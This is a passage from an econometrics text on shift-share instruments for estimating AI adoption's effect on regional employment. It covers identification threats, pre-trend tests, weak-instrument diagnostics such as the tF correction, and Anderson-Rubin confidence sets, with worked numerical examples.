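The simplest case is $q_k = 1$, which makes $Q_i$ the sum of the shares. If the shares always sum to one, this is the constant term. But some data leave industries out. Suppose AI use rose by 8 points in every industry that a survey covers. A town with 80 percent of its workers in covered industries gets an instrument of 6.4, and a town with 60 percent gets 4.8. The difference reflects only the size of the uncovered industries, and controlling for the sum of shares removes it.

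### Which route suits which AI instrument

A fixed occupational exposure score is hard to defend as a random shock. Actuaries score high and dancers score low because of what their jobs involve, so the industries with high scores are mostly those that employ graduates at desks. Towns that specialise in these industries have had different employment trends for reasons that predate AI. A researcher could add share-weighted controls for education, pay and computer use, and argue that the remaining differences between scores are random. But if these differences are mostly noise in the ratings, they won't predict adoption, and the instrument will be weak. Instruments of this kind therefore have to rely on the shares being exogenous. If the score takes effect in 2023, the study must assume that, without AI, employment in towns that specialise in insurance and in other towns would have moved in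 parallel after 2023.

The same applies to the instrument that multiplies an occupation's exposure by its country's adoption rate. The exposure score is the share, and with only 35 countries, relying on exogenous shifts would not help much even if adoption rates were random.

National growth in AI jobs is a better candidate for the shift route because it measures a change over known years. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) explicitly take this route in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. They study US commuting zones over 2000–2010 and 2010–2020, combining 1980 industry shares with the national growth of AI-related jobs in 188 industries. They argue mainly that most zones are too small relative to the country for a local shock to move the national figures. They also recalculated the shifts for each zone without that zone's data, and still found a negative effect on employment.

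This deals with only part of the problem. The shift route requires that an industry's AI-job growth be unrelated to the average unobserved trend across the places where it operates. A nationwide software boom would violate this requirement by increasing both AI hiring in software and employment in every software town, however small. Neither the shares nor the leave-one-out calculation corrects for this, so the case for the shift route depends on the industry-level controls.

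Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reduces the problem by combining local shares from 1990 with AI adoption in the European Union, which an American boom should not affect. Huang also drops the 1 percent of zones with the highest exposure, in case places like Silicon Valley influence adoption worldwide, and the estimate stays negative.

The European data cover only 27 industries, compared with 47 in the American survey behind the measure of exposure that Huang instruments. Huang argues that the coarser classification is not much of a concern because the first stage is strong, but a strong first stage only establishes relevance. If validity rests on exogenous shifts, the effective number of shocks matters, and it must be below 27 because industries differ in size. Thirteen of the 27 are branches of manufacturing, which may well share the same shocks. The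 European list also omits finance, education and health care, so the shares sum to less than one unless Huang rescaled them to the covered industries. The listed controls include the manufacturing share but not the sum of shares, and two towns with the same manufacturing share can have very different shares of workers in the omitted industries.

One can also argue that patent-based shifts are exogenous, although inventors may be responding to worldwide demand in an industry. The case for tailored shares is strongest for university hiring networks. A bank's past recruitment from Boston University exposes it to changes in that university's supply of graduates, including ordinary software engineers, but has less to do with import competition or consumer demand.

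### How concentrated the AI shifts are

The AI-job shifts of Bonfiglioli and colleagues are very uneven across industries. Each shift is the change in AI-related jobs over a decade divided by the industry's employment in 2000. The average across the two decades was 0.0241 in computer systems design and 0.0156 in software publishing, or about 2.4 and 1.6 extra jobs per 100 workers. The next highest were executive offices and legislative bodies, at 0.0078, and the management of companies, at 0.0071. Finance and insurance ranked ninth, at 0.0019, and household appliance stores ranked last, at −0.0048.

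Outside the top ten and bottom ten, every industry's average shift lies between −0.0005 and 0.0017. Even if all of these industries were as far from the mean as that range permits, the two computing industries would account for roughly two thirds of the variance in the 188 average shifts, counting each industry equally. The effective number of shocks wouldn't show this, because it depends on the sizes of industries and not on their shifts. Computing employed few people in 1980, so it counts for less when the shifts are weighted by employment, but the places with the most computing still get very high values of the instrument.

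It's also unclear how much of the growth was AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues used a list of 54 software titles for machine learning and data work to identify 19 occupations whose job adverts often ask for them. These include data scientists and statisticians, but also web developers, network administrators and computer support staff. When they counted only data scientists, the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in adoption was almost the same. This suggests that the choice of occupations matters little to the estimate, although data scientists probably work in much the same industries as web developers.

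### Threats to the exclusion restriction

AI-producing industries break the exclusion restriction because a town whose firms sell AI software gains jobs from AI's success even if no local employer uses it. These gains would tend to hide job losses from adoption. To address this, Bonfiglioli and colleagues removed the tenth of industries with the largest shifts from both the adoption measure and the instrument. The effect on employment remained negative and of similar size, so the two computing industries can't explain all of it. A researcher who removes industries must either control for the sum of shares or rescale the remaining shares.

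Industries that adopted computers early also tend to adopt AI, and the effects of computers on jobs may take decades to play out. The natural way to separate these effects from those of AI is to add a share-weighted control for investment in digital technology. Bonfiglioli and colleagues added controls for software, computers and communications equipment per worker, and their estimate barely changed. The first stage also barely changed in most of these regressions, which suggests that the controls overlap little with the growth of AI jobs. This could mean that AI is distinct from earlier technology, or that capital investment is a poor measure of the growth in ordinary IT work.

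Another check relies on their industry shares being fixed. Adding a constant for each commuting zone removes any trend that continues at the same pace across both decades, leaving only the acceleration in AI hiring after 2010. The estimate was still negative. In Huang's data, AI overlaps with factory automation, because the American survey counts automated guided vehicles as AI and the European one counts autonomous robots. Huang controls for exposure to industrial robots, but factory automation may still account for some of the effect.

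The American Enterprise Institute reports that regions with more science and engineering graduates, more patents and tighter labour markets were more likely to adopt AI, and that some of the fastest growth in AI jobs was in suburban areas or areas suited to remote work. Each of these characteristics could affect employment directly. For example, firms in a tight labour market may turn to AI because they can't find staff, while employment grows slowly because few people are left to hire. In a regression, the slow growth might then look like an effect of AI.

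Both commuting-zone studies control for the initial share of college graduates. Adding the initial unemployment rate would help account for tight labour markets, and adding a share-weighted measure of how much of each industry's work people can do from home would help account for remote work. Ending the sample before the pandemic is a simpler test. Bonfiglioli and colleagues replaced their 2017–2021 data with data for 2017–2019, and Huang moved the end year from 2021 to 2019. Neither change altered the main conclusion.

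**Interest rates and the hiring reversal.** The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates hit technology firms especially hard because they often depend on profits far in the future, and many were also reversing heavy pandemic hiring. Both problems affect studies of generative AI, but not samples that end in 2021. A researcher could estimate each industry's sensitivity to interest rates from earlier rate increases and add it as a share-weighted control, with a separate coefficient for each year. Hiring growth in 2020 and 2021 could control for the reversal in the same way. Monthly data allow a further test, because a decline that began before ChatGPT's release can't be due to ChatGPT.

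Another approach is to compare workers within firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use American payroll data and find a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-level shocks. This control removes the effect of higher interest rates if a firm cuts all its jobs by the same proportion, but not if it freezes graduate recruitment in software and keeps its other staff.

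No list of controls can be complete, so Bonfiglioli and colleagues also calculated how large a violation of the exclusion restriction would overturn their result. They allowed the instrument to affect employment directly and widened the confidence interval accordingly. The 90 percent interval began to include zero when the direct effect was about 60 percent as large as the effect of a comparable change in AI adoption. That margin is sizeable, but a direct effect that large can't be ruled out because AI use is so closely related to other digital technology.

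### Tests on employment before AI

AI adoption after 2010 can't have caused job losses before 2010. If it appears to, some older trend is probably affecting the instrument. Huang tested the European instrument this way, by regressing the change in the employment-to-population ratio between 1980 and 2010 on AI exposure in 2010–2021. The coefficient was 2.2 (standard error 4.7), compared with a main estimate of −7.5 for 2010–2021. Huang concludes that long-run common factors are unlikely to explain the main result.

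The test is less decisive than this suggests because the standard error is large. The usual 95 percent interval for the earlier period runs from −7.1 to 11.5. The earlier period covers 30 years and the main estimate covers 11, so a steady trend at the bottom of the interval would contribute 11/30 × −7.1 = −2.6, about a third of the main estimate. When Huang builds the instrument with 1995 shares, the same calculation gives −4.3 out of −5.7, or about three quarters. The data are consistent with no earlier trend, but also with one large enough to matter. A single 30-year change can also hide a reversal: if exposed zones gained jobs until 2000 and lost them for the next ten years, the total could be close to zero even though employment was already falling when AI arrived.

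Huang's 2025 revision of *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* adds the same test for wages and again finds no significant relationship from 1980 to 2010.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues ran a much more precise version of this test. They regressed employment changes in the 1980s and 1990s on AI adoption in the 2000s and 2010s, and found a coefficient of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.17. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.08 to 0.59, so a steady trend over equally long periods could explain very little of their main estimate of −1.6. But they kept the controls from the main regression, which describe the zones in 2000 or later. A zone that lost its factories in the 1990s had a smaller manufacturing share by 2000, so these controls may absorb part of the trend that the test is meant to detect. Both sets of intervals also depend on standard errors that may be too small when regions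 share the same industries.

Even a perfect result on a pre-trend test cannot rule out shocks that arrived at the same time as AI. Towns with many software jobs could have followed the national trend for 30 years and still have lost jobs in 2022 because interest rates rose.

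## Weak instruments and the Anderson-Rubin test

An instrument that satisfies the exclusion restriction can still give misleading estimates if it barely affects AI adoption. Economists call an instrument weak when its true first-stage effect is not much larger than the sampling error in the estimate of that effect. The denominator of the 2SLS ratio may then be close to zero.

### How a weak first stage distorts the estimate

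In the example with four kinds of town, the estimate matched the true effect of −0.2 because booms were equally common in high-instrument and low-instrument towns. Real samples are rarely so balanced. Suppose that, by chance, 60 percent of the high-instrument towns and 40 percent of the low-instrument towns are booming, or the other way round. A boom adds 4 points to AI use and 2.2 points to employment growth, after subtracting the jobs the extra AI destroys. The table gives the 2SLS estimate for instruments of three strengths.

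| Booming towns (high group, low group) | Instrument adds 4 points | Instrument adds 1 point | Instrument adds nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 40% | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 50%, 50% | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0/0 |
| 40%, 60% | −0.39 | −3.20 | 0.55 |

For the instrument that adds 1 point, more booms in the high group make the measured first stage 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 and the measured reduced form −0.2 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.24. The estimate is then 0.13, so AI appears to create jobs. The opposite imbalance, which is just as likely, cuts the measured first stage to 0.2 and makes the estimate −3.2. Imbalances of the same size thus move the estimate by 0.33 in one direction and by 3 in the other, so its distribution is far from a bell curve.

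The irrelevant instrument gives an estimate of 0.55 whichever group has more booms. This is 2.2/4, the slope that booms alone create, and ordinary regression gives the same slope among towns with the same instrument value. (The ordinary slope across all the towns was 0.175, halfway between 0.55 and −0.2, because the instrument accounted for half of the variation in AI use.) A weak instrument therefore pulls the estimate towards the ordinary regression result that researchers were trying to avoid.

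This bias fades fairly quickly as the instrument gets stronger, but the problem with the confidence interval is more persistent. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, show that the median bias of the one-instrument estimate is at most 41 percent of the bias in ordinary regression when the true first stage equals its standard error, and at most 5 percent when the true first stage is twice its standard error.

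Textbooks justify the usual interval by letting the sample grow while the true first stage stays fixed. Eventually the first-stage estimate is so precise that it can't come near zero, and the ratio of the reduced-form to the first-stage coefficient is approximately normal. This argument doesn't help a researcher with 722 commuting zones and a first stage of two standard errors. In 1997 Staiger and Stock instead let the true first stage shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. The standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the first stage stays at two standard errors however large the sample gets. This assumption is a mathematical device for keeping the weak-instrument problem present in large samples, not a claim that real instruments weaken as data accumulate. The two coefficients are still approximately normal, but their ratio isn't. Meng (2026), in *Weak-Instrument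 Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, shows that the same thing happens when machine learning removes the influence of the controls: the estimate doesn't converge on the true effect, and the usual t-statistic doesn't follow a normal distribution.

Write $\hat\delta$ for the reduced-form coefficient and $\hat\pi$ for the first-stage coefficient, with variances $\sigma_\delta^2$ and $\sigma_\pi^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{\delta\pi}$. Researchers calculate the usual confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, from the standard error of the estimate $\hat\beta = \hat\delta/\hat\pi$:

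$$\mathrm{se}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_\delta^2 - 2\hat\beta\,\sigma_{\delta\pi} + \hat\beta^2\sigma_\pi^2}}{|\hat\pi|}$$

The estimate appears in this formula, so chance variation that shifts the estimate also changes its apparent precision. Suppose the first stage in the towns has a standard error of 0.5 and the reduced form a standard error of 0.3, with a covariance of 0.1375 because booms raise both coefficients. For the instrument that adds 1 point, the sample with an estimate of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.13, and its Wald interval of −0.13 to 0.40 excludes the true effect. The sample with an estimate of −3.2 has a standard error of 9.4.

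Bootstrapping, which re-estimates the effect on many resampled versions of the data, doesn't solve this. Andrews, Stock and Sun explain in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* that the bootstrap treats the estimated first stage as the true one, and that this estimate is never exactly zero. The bootstrap therefore always resamples as if the instrument were relevant, even if the actual instrument is not.

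### Measures of instrument strength

The standard measure of instrument strength is the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, $F = (\hat\pi/\sigma_\pi)^2$, which is 64 for the instrument that adds 4 points. Most applied researchers treat an instrument as strong if F exceeds 10, a rule of thumb that Staiger and Stock introduced.

Stock and Yogo later worked out what such thresholds guarantee about bias and false positives. According to Andrews and colleagues' survey, an F of about 10 is enough to conclude that the worst-case bias of 2SLS is under a tenth of the worst-case bias of ordinary regression, if there are between 3 and 30 instruments. This guarantee doesn't apply to the typical shift-share study, which has a single instrument, because near-zero denominators then produce such extreme values that the 2SLS estimate has no mean. The relevant thresholds for these studies limit false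 positives. An F above 8.96 gives confidence that a nominal 5 percent test rejects a true hypothesis at most 15 percent of the time. For a limit of 10 percent, *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) gives Stock and Yogo's threshold as 16.38.

Stock and Yogo assumed that errors have the same variance everywhere and are unrelated across observations. Regional data almost never satisfy this. The effective F of Montiel Olea and Pflueger allows for unequal variances and clustering:

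$$F_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat\pi' Q\, \hat\pi}{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma_{\pi\pi} Q)}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the list of first-stage coefficients, $\hat\Sigma_{\pi\pi}$ is their robust variance matrix and $Q$ is the average of the squares and cross-products of the instruments after removing controls. The numerator is the quantity that 2SLS divides by, and the denominator is the average value the numerator would take from noise alone. With one instrument, the effective F is the squared ratio of the first-stage coefficient to its robust standard error. With several, the ordinary F and the usual robust F can both be very large even when the instruments are very weak, which is why Andrews and colleagues recommend the effective version. Any F is reliable only if the standard errors behind it are correct. If the correct standard error is twice the reported one, a reported F of 40 should be 10.

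Lee and colleagues examined how to make the ordinary t-test a true 5 percent test with one instrument, whatever the strength of the instrument or the severity of the confounding. Requiring F above 10 and a t-statistic above 1.96 gives false positives up to 11.3 percent of the time, even assuming that researchers draw no conclusion when F is below 10. To reduce this to 5 percent, researchers can either keep 1.96 and raise the threshold for F to 104.7, or keep the F threshold of 10 and replace 1.96 with 3.43.

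Their tF correction avoids a single cut-off by making the critical value depend on F. These are some values from their table:

| First-stage F | Critical value replacing 1.96 | Width relative to Wald interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 18.66 | 9.5 |
| 6.25 | 4.92 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.65 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 2.80 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 2.46 | 1.3 |
| 49 | 2.16 | 1.1 |
| 81 | 2.02 | 1.03 |

The misleading sample of towns had a first stage of 1.8, so its F is 13 and the correction raises the critical value to 3.03. The interval widens from [−0.13, 0.40] to [−0.27, 0.54], which includes the true effect of −0.2. A reader can do this calculation for any one-instrument study that reports an estimate, a standard error and an F.

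A sizeable minority of published results lose significance under the tF correction. Lee and colleagues collected 1,310 one-instrument estimates from 57 papers in the *American Economic Review*. The median F was 42, and a quarter of the F values were below about 12. Among results that passed both conventional tests, about a fifth lost significance under tF, compared with half or more under either of the two fixed cut-offs. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) replicates more than 60 studies and finds that 13 percent lose significance under tF.

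### How much the problem matters with one instrument

The tF correction guards against the worst case, which Angrist and Kolesár argue rarely occurs. Whether it occurs depends on the endogeneity $\rho$, the correlation between the sampling error in the first stage and the sampling error in $\hat\delta - \beta\hat\pi$. In simple settings, $\rho$ equals the correlation between the unexplained part of adoption and the unobserved causes of employment growth. When $\rho$ is moderate, a weak first stage biases the estimate but also inflates its standard error, which widens the interval enough to compensate. Angrist and Kolesár calculate that a nominal 5 percent test rejects a true hypothesis at most 10 percent of the time if $|\rho|$ is below 0.76, even if the instrument is irrelevant, and at most 5 percent of the time if $|\rho|$ is below 0.565.

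They estimated $\rho$ in three well-known studies, of schooling and wages, family size and mothers' work, and class size and test scores. The largest value was 0.47. They also give a reason to expect modest values elsewhere, based on the approximation

$$\rho \approx \frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y}\,(\beta_{\text{OLS}} - \beta)$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose the ordinary regression of employment growth on AI adoption gives a coefficient near zero. For $\rho$ to reach 0.565, a one-standard-deviation rise in adoption would have to change employment growth by more than half a standard deviation, so AI would account for about a third of all the variation in employment growth between places. Few economists would expect that for the 2010s. By the same formula, a published 2SLS estimate that is many times larger than its ordinary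 counterpart is a warning sign.

Measurement error can also create endogeneity. If $r$ is the share of the variation in measured adoption that is real, Angrist and Kolesár's bound for a weak instrument is roughly $\rho^2 \le 1 - r$. They take 0.65 as a cautious value of $r$ for common labour-market variables, which caps $\rho$ at 0.59. Measures of AI use in a small region, based on a handful of survey responses or job adverts, could easily be noisier. The cap passes 0.76 once $r$ falls below about 0.42, although $\rho$ would only get near the cap if adoption explained nearly all of the outcome.

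Simulations by Andrews and colleagues, calibrated to published estimates, partly support this optimism. Among designs with one instrument, the highest false-positive rate for a nominal 5 percent test was 7.1 percent when the simulations took each paper's estimates as the truth, but it exceeded 40 percent when they allowed for uncertainty about those estimates. A weak instrument gives an imprecise estimate of $\beta$ and therefore of $\rho$, so severe endogeneity is hardest to rule out with the data when it would do the most harm. An argument that the test is safe then has to rely on outside knowledge about plausible effect sizes.

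Keane and Neal (2023) raise a different objection in *Instrument strength in IV estimation and inference*, which doesn't depend on the overall rate of false positives. They point out that the 2SLS standard error is artificially small in the samples whose estimates are most affected by the bias of ordinary regression. If that bias is positive, the t-test has little power to detect a true negative effect. In *A New Perspective on Weak Instruments*, they report that one-tailed t-tests remain badly distorted until F approaches 10,000.

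The towns show the same asymmetry with an F around 64. The unbalanced sample that gives −0.08 has a standard error of 0.07, while the one that gives −0.39 has a standard error of 0.15. In the sample with the larger apparent job loss, the t-statistic is only −2.6, but the reduced form is −1.24 with a standard error of 0.3, which gives a ratio of −4.1. The ordinary test therefore leaves out much of the evidence for an effect. The towns exaggerate this asymmetry because booms drive nearly all the noise in both coefficients and $\rho$ is 0.95.

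Angrist and Kolesár reply that confidence intervals are normally judged by how often they cover the truth across all samples, not by how they behave at particular estimates. They note that other respectable intervals also make all their errors on one side. This is a fair defence of the 95 percent label, but the direction of the errors matters when studying AI and jobs. Local booms probably bias ordinary regression towards job gains, while the main hypothesis is job losses, so a researcher who relies on the t-test is less likely to detect real losses. The Anderson-Rubin test, available since 1949, does not have this asymmetry.

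### Deriving the Anderson-Rubin test

T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin's idea was to avoid the ratio altogether. Pick a candidate effect $b$ and subtract $b$ times AI adoption from employment growth. From the model,

$$y_i - b x_i = (\beta - b)\,x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If $b$ is the true effect, subtracting $b x_i$ from $y_i$ leaves only $\varepsilon_i$, which is uncorrelated with a valid instrument. The Anderson-Rubin test therefore regresses $y_i - b x_i$ on the instrument and rejects $b$ if the instrument's coefficient differs significantly from zero.

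In the original balanced example, testing the candidate −0.2 means adding 0.2 times AI use to each town's employment growth. The adjusted values are then 4 and 7 in both the low-instrument and high-instrument towns. Because the instrument does not predict these values, the test does not reject −0.2. For 0.175, the ordinary regression estimate, we instead subtract 0.175 times AI use, and the adjusted values average 2.5 in the low-instrument towns and 1.0 in the high-instrument towns. This gap of −1.5 is evidence against 0.175.

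The coefficient from this regression is $\hat\delta - b\hat\pi$, so the squared test statistic is

$$\mathrm{AR}(b) = \frac{(\hat\delta - b\hat\pi)^2}{\sigma_\delta^2 - 2b\,\sigma_{\delta\pi} + b^2\sigma_\pi^2}$$

and the test rejects at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 3.84, which is $1.96^2$. Since $b$ is a fixed number, $\hat\delta - b\hat\pi$ is a weighted sum of two approximately normal coefficients. It is itself approximately normal whether $\pi$ is large, tiny or zero. The Wald test differs only in calculating the variance at the estimate $\hat\beta$ instead of at the candidate $b$, and that substitution causes the failure.

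At $b = 0$ the formula reduces to $\hat\delta^2/\sigma_\delta^2$, the square of the ordinary t-statistic for the reduced form. The AR test of "AI has no effect" is therefore the same as the test of whether the instrument predicts the outcome. A regression of employment growth on a shift-share exposure measure provides this test and needs no adoption data. Angrist and Kolesár find it hard to imagine a persuasive claim that a one-instrument estimate is significant when its reduced form is indistinguishable from zero.

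### The shape of the confidence set

The AR set contains every $b$ that the test doesn't reject. Multiplying out $\mathrm{AR}(b) \le 3.84$ gives a quadratic inequality:

$$(\hat\pi^2 - 3.84\,\sigma_\pi^2)\,b^2 - 2(\hat\delta\hat\pi - 3.84\,\sigma_{\delta\pi})\,b + (\hat\delta^2 - 3.84\,\sigma_\delta^2) \le 0$$

If $F$ exceeds 3.84, the coefficient on $b^2$ is positive, so the curve opens upwards and the solution is the bounded interval between its two roots. If $F$ is below 3.84, the curve opens downwards and the solution is unbounded. It is the whole line if the curve never rises above zero, and otherwise everything outside the two roots.

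For a very large $b$, the variable $y_i - b x_i$ is almost entirely AI adoption, so testing $b$ amounts to testing whether the instrument predicts adoption. If the instrument doesn't detectably predict adoption, the test can't rule out even arbitrarily large effects. With one instrument, the confidence set can't be empty, because setting $b$ to the 2SLS estimate makes $\hat\delta - b\hat\pi$ exactly zero, so the test never rejects that value.

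Here are the two kinds of set for five samples of towns, using the same standard errors and covariance as before. The true effect is −0.2 in every sample.

| True first stage and booms (high, low) | F | Estimate | Wald interval | AR set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points; 50%, 50% | 64 | −0.20 | −0.39 to −0.01 | −0.45 to −0.04 |
| 1 point; 60%, 40% | 13 | 0.13 | −0.13 to 0.40 | −0.40 to 0.32 |
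| 1 point; 50%, 50% | 4 | −0.20 | −0.97 to 0.57 | −37 to 0.21 |
| 1 point; 40%, 60% | 0.16 | −3.20 | −21.6 to 15.2 | Below −0.05 or above 1.47 |
| Zero; 60%, 40% | 2.6 | 0.55 | 0.26 to 0.84 | Whole line |

With the strong instrument, the Wald interval and the AR set are similar, but the AR set extends further towards large job losses. When F is 4, just over the limit, the AR set is bounded but extends to −37, an implausible effect that the data can't exclude. In the bottom row, the Wald interval shows a clearly positive effect of AI even though the instrument is unrelated to AI.

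The pair of rays arises because the reduced form in that sample is significantly negative, which rules out a zero effect, while the first stage could be slightly positive or slightly negative. A small positive first stage implies that AI destroys jobs, and a small negative one implies that AI creates them. In either case, the effect must be big enough to account for the reduced form. A researcher who is sure that the instrument can't reduce adoption might reasonably ignore the positive ray, but the conclusion that AI destroys jobs would then depend on that assumption.

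If the instrument might be irrelevant, a valid method must sometimes report an unbounded set, because the data might contain no information about $\beta$. A method that always reports a finite interval will miss some values of $\beta$ too often. *Adaptive Inference with Weak Instruments* (Shukla and Basu) reports intervals six times tighter than AR when instruments are weak, with coverage of at least 96 percent on synthetic data. The method mixes 2SLS with a "bias-controlled" estimator such as ordinary regression, so the extra precision depends on limiting the ordinary regression's bias. Studies of AI adoption need an instrument because that bias is unknown.

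Moreira proved that, with one instrument, no other unbiased test has more power than AR, an unbiased test being one that rejects false values at least as often as the true one. AR's main drawback is a longer interval when F is low. Andrews and colleagues computed AR sets for 34 published one-instrument estimates. Two sets were infinite, and the other 32 were on average 56.5 percent longer than the Wald intervals. The average difference was 20.3 percent for estimates with a reported F above 10 and 0.04 percent for those with an F above 50.

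A reader can often calculate the AR set from a published table. The only ingredient that papers don't usually report is the covariance, and Angrist and Kolesár recover it by rearranging the formula for the 2SLS standard error:

$$\sigma_{\delta\pi} = \frac{\sigma_\pi^2\hat\beta^2 - \hat\pi^2\,\mathrm{se}(\hat\beta)^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}{2\hat\beta}$$

For the strong instrument in the table, this is (0.01 − 0.155 + 0.09)/(−0.4) = 0.1375, as expected. All the regressions must use the same sample, controls and clustering, and rounding in the published figures can make the answer unreliable when $\hat\beta$ is close to zero. If the paper omits the reduced form, we can still use the estimate, its standard error and F to find a range for the length of the AR interval. At an F of 16, for example, the AR interval is between 14.7 and 31.6 percent longer than the Wald interval, depending on the estimated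 $\rho$.

### Several instruments

Under the exogenous-shares route, some researchers enter each industry share as a separate instrument and use 2SLS to estimate the weights rather than fixing them with the shifts. With $k$ instruments, the AR test checks jointly whether any of them predict $y_i - b x_i$. The test remains valid however weak the instruments are, but it loses power because it tests for departures in $k$ directions when a wrong value of $b$ produces a departure in only one.

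Suppose a wrong $b$ adds 10 to the expected value of the test statistic. With one instrument, the critical value is 3.84 and the test rejects in about 88 percent of samples. With ten instruments, the critical value rises to 18.3 and the test rejects in only about 54 percent.

The AR set can also be empty in this setting. Different shares may imply different effects, as in the earlier example where information gave −0.30 and manufacturing gave −0.50. If the estimates differ by more than chance allows, no single $b$ makes every coefficient zero. Either at least one share is an invalid instrument, or AI's effect differs between places. A very short AR set is therefore ambiguous, because the data may be informative or the estimates may differ so much that the test rejects nearly every value of $b$. With several instruments, an AR set needs an accompanying test of whether the instruments give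 consistent estimates.

Two other tests recover the lost power by using the first-stage estimates to work out which direction matters. Kleibergen's score test gives the most weight to instruments that appear to move adoption, then uses the critical value for a single direction. Moreira's conditional likelihood-ratio test first removes the part of the first-stage estimates that is correlated with $\hat\delta - b\hat\pi$. The remainder is uncorrelated with this difference, so the test can use it to measure the instruments' strength and set the critical value, which is higher when the instruments look weak. Both tests match the ordinary t-test when instruments are strong. Andrews and colleagues recommend the conditional likelihood-ratio test when errors are independent with equal variances. For clustered data, which most shift-share studies use, they find several generalisations of the test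 but no consensus on which is best.

Having many weak instruments is a particular problem for ordinary 2SLS, because it biases the estimate towards the ordinary regression estimate while the standard errors stay small. In the 1990s, Bound, Jaeger and Baker re-ran a famous study of schooling that used 180 instruments based on quarter of birth. Angrist and Kolesár recount that they got much the same estimates and standard errors when they replaced the real quarters with random ones. Using 188 industry shares as separate instruments for 722 commuting zones risks the same problem. *Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2020) develops a version of the AR test for such cases, which leaves out each observation's contribution to its own prediction. However, the test assumes independent observations, and places with the same industries are not independent. It is usually simpler to keep the single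 combined instrument, which also gives the one-instrument AR test its full power.

### When the exclusion restriction is false

The AR test still relies on the exclusion restriction. In the earlier example where offshoring lowered the reduced form to −1.2, the AR confidence set centres on the wrong estimate of −0.3, and more data would shrink the set around that number. The test's robustness to weak instruments therefore doesn't address the concern that an AI instrument may actually capture exposure to cloud computing.

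Recent work does allow researchers to relax both assumptions together. Jung Hyub Lee (2026), in *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test*, adds a direct effect of the instrument to the model, $y_i = \beta x_i + \gamma z_i + \varepsilon_i$, and asks the researcher to state in advance how large $\gamma$ could be. The test keeps a candidate $b$ if the ordinary AR test would accept it for at least one permitted value of $\gamma$. With one instrument and a limit of $|\gamma| \le g$, this amounts to shrinking the numerator before squaring it:

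$$\mathrm{pAR}(b) = \frac{\max(|\hat\delta - b\hat\pi| - g,\ 0)^2}{\sigma_\delta^2 - 2b\,\sigma_{\delta\pi} + b^2\sigma_\pi^2}$$

In a very large sample, the values that the test does not reject run from $(\delta - g)/\pi$ to $(\delta + g)/\pi$ if $\pi$ is positive. With $g = 0.4$ and a first stage of 4, the offshoring example gives −0.4 to −0.2, which just includes the true effect. With a first stage of only 1, the same $g$ gives −1.0 to −0.2. Once a researcher allows for a small violation of the exclusion restriction, a weak first stage makes the estimate less precise even with unlimited data.

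In Lee's simulations with one instrument and 500 observations, the ordinary AR test rejected the true effect in 61 percent of samples when the direct effect was half the permitted maximum, while the profiled version almost never did. With a direct effect at the maximum, the ordinary test rejected the true effect in 99 percent of samples and the profiled test in 2.5 percent. The profiled test is conservative by design, so it will also retain many false values. Its exact guarantee requires independent, normally distributed errors with constant variance, which regional data are unlikely to satisfy. Bonfiglioli and colleagues made a similar allowance for direct effects in their study of AI and employment. Lee's method makes such calculations valid when the first stage is weak, but the researcher still has to defend the choice of $g$.

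### Why screening on F backfires, and when to use AR

Many researchers check F first and abandon the instrument if F is below 10. In the earlier example of an instrument that adds 1 point, F was 13 when booms happened to favour the high-instrument towns and 0.16 when they favoured the low-instrument towns. Screening on F keeps the first sample and discards the second, so it selects samples in which chance has aligned the instrument with the booms. In those samples, the estimates are closest to those from ordinary regression and the standard errors are smallest.

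Andrews and colleagues simulated the effect of screening samples by their F statistic. Without screening, the worst false-positive rate of a nominal 5 percent test was under 35 percent. When they dropped every sample with an effective F below 10, it exceeded 70 percent. Published papers show signs of such selection, with many reported F statistics just above 10. Researchers studying AI face an additional temptation, because they can build the instrument from any of several exposure indices and keep the one with the highest F. The AR test doesn't protect against this selection either, because its 5 percent error rate is an average over all samples, not just those that pass the screen.

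Lee and colleagues prove that using the t-test when F is high and the AR test when it is low does not give a true 5 percent test, whatever the threshold for F. Screening on the sign of the first stage is less harmful. Angrist and Kolesár show that, if theory implies that the instrument raises adoption, discarding estimates with a negative first stage roughly halves the median bias and barely changes coverage.

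With one instrument, the sensible rule is to choose it for its validity and report the AR set whatever the value of F. Using the AR set instead of the Wald interval makes little difference when F is above about 50, unless the claim is one-sided or the estimate is close to that from ordinary regression, where Keane and Neal's asymmetry still matters. Below 50, the AR set is needed unless the researcher can argue from outside evidence that $\rho$ is moderate. Below 3.84, no finite 95 percent interval is available without further assumptions. For a published study that reports only a Wald interval, the reduced-form t-statistic gives the AR test of a zero effect, and the tF table gives a cautious interval if the paper doesn't report enough to reconstruct the AR set.

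## Standard errors when regions share the same industries

Regional studies usually calculate standard errors as if errors in different states were unrelated. But Hartford, Connecticut and Des Moines, Iowa both have many insurers. If insurers move claims processing abroad, employment growth falls in both cities for a reason the regression doesn't control for. Both cities also get similar values of any instrument built from industry shares. Clustering by state allows for correlated errors within each state but still treats the errors in Hartford and Des Moines as independent.

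In symbols, the error contains a shift-share term of its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sum_k s_{ik}\,\nu_k + u_i$$

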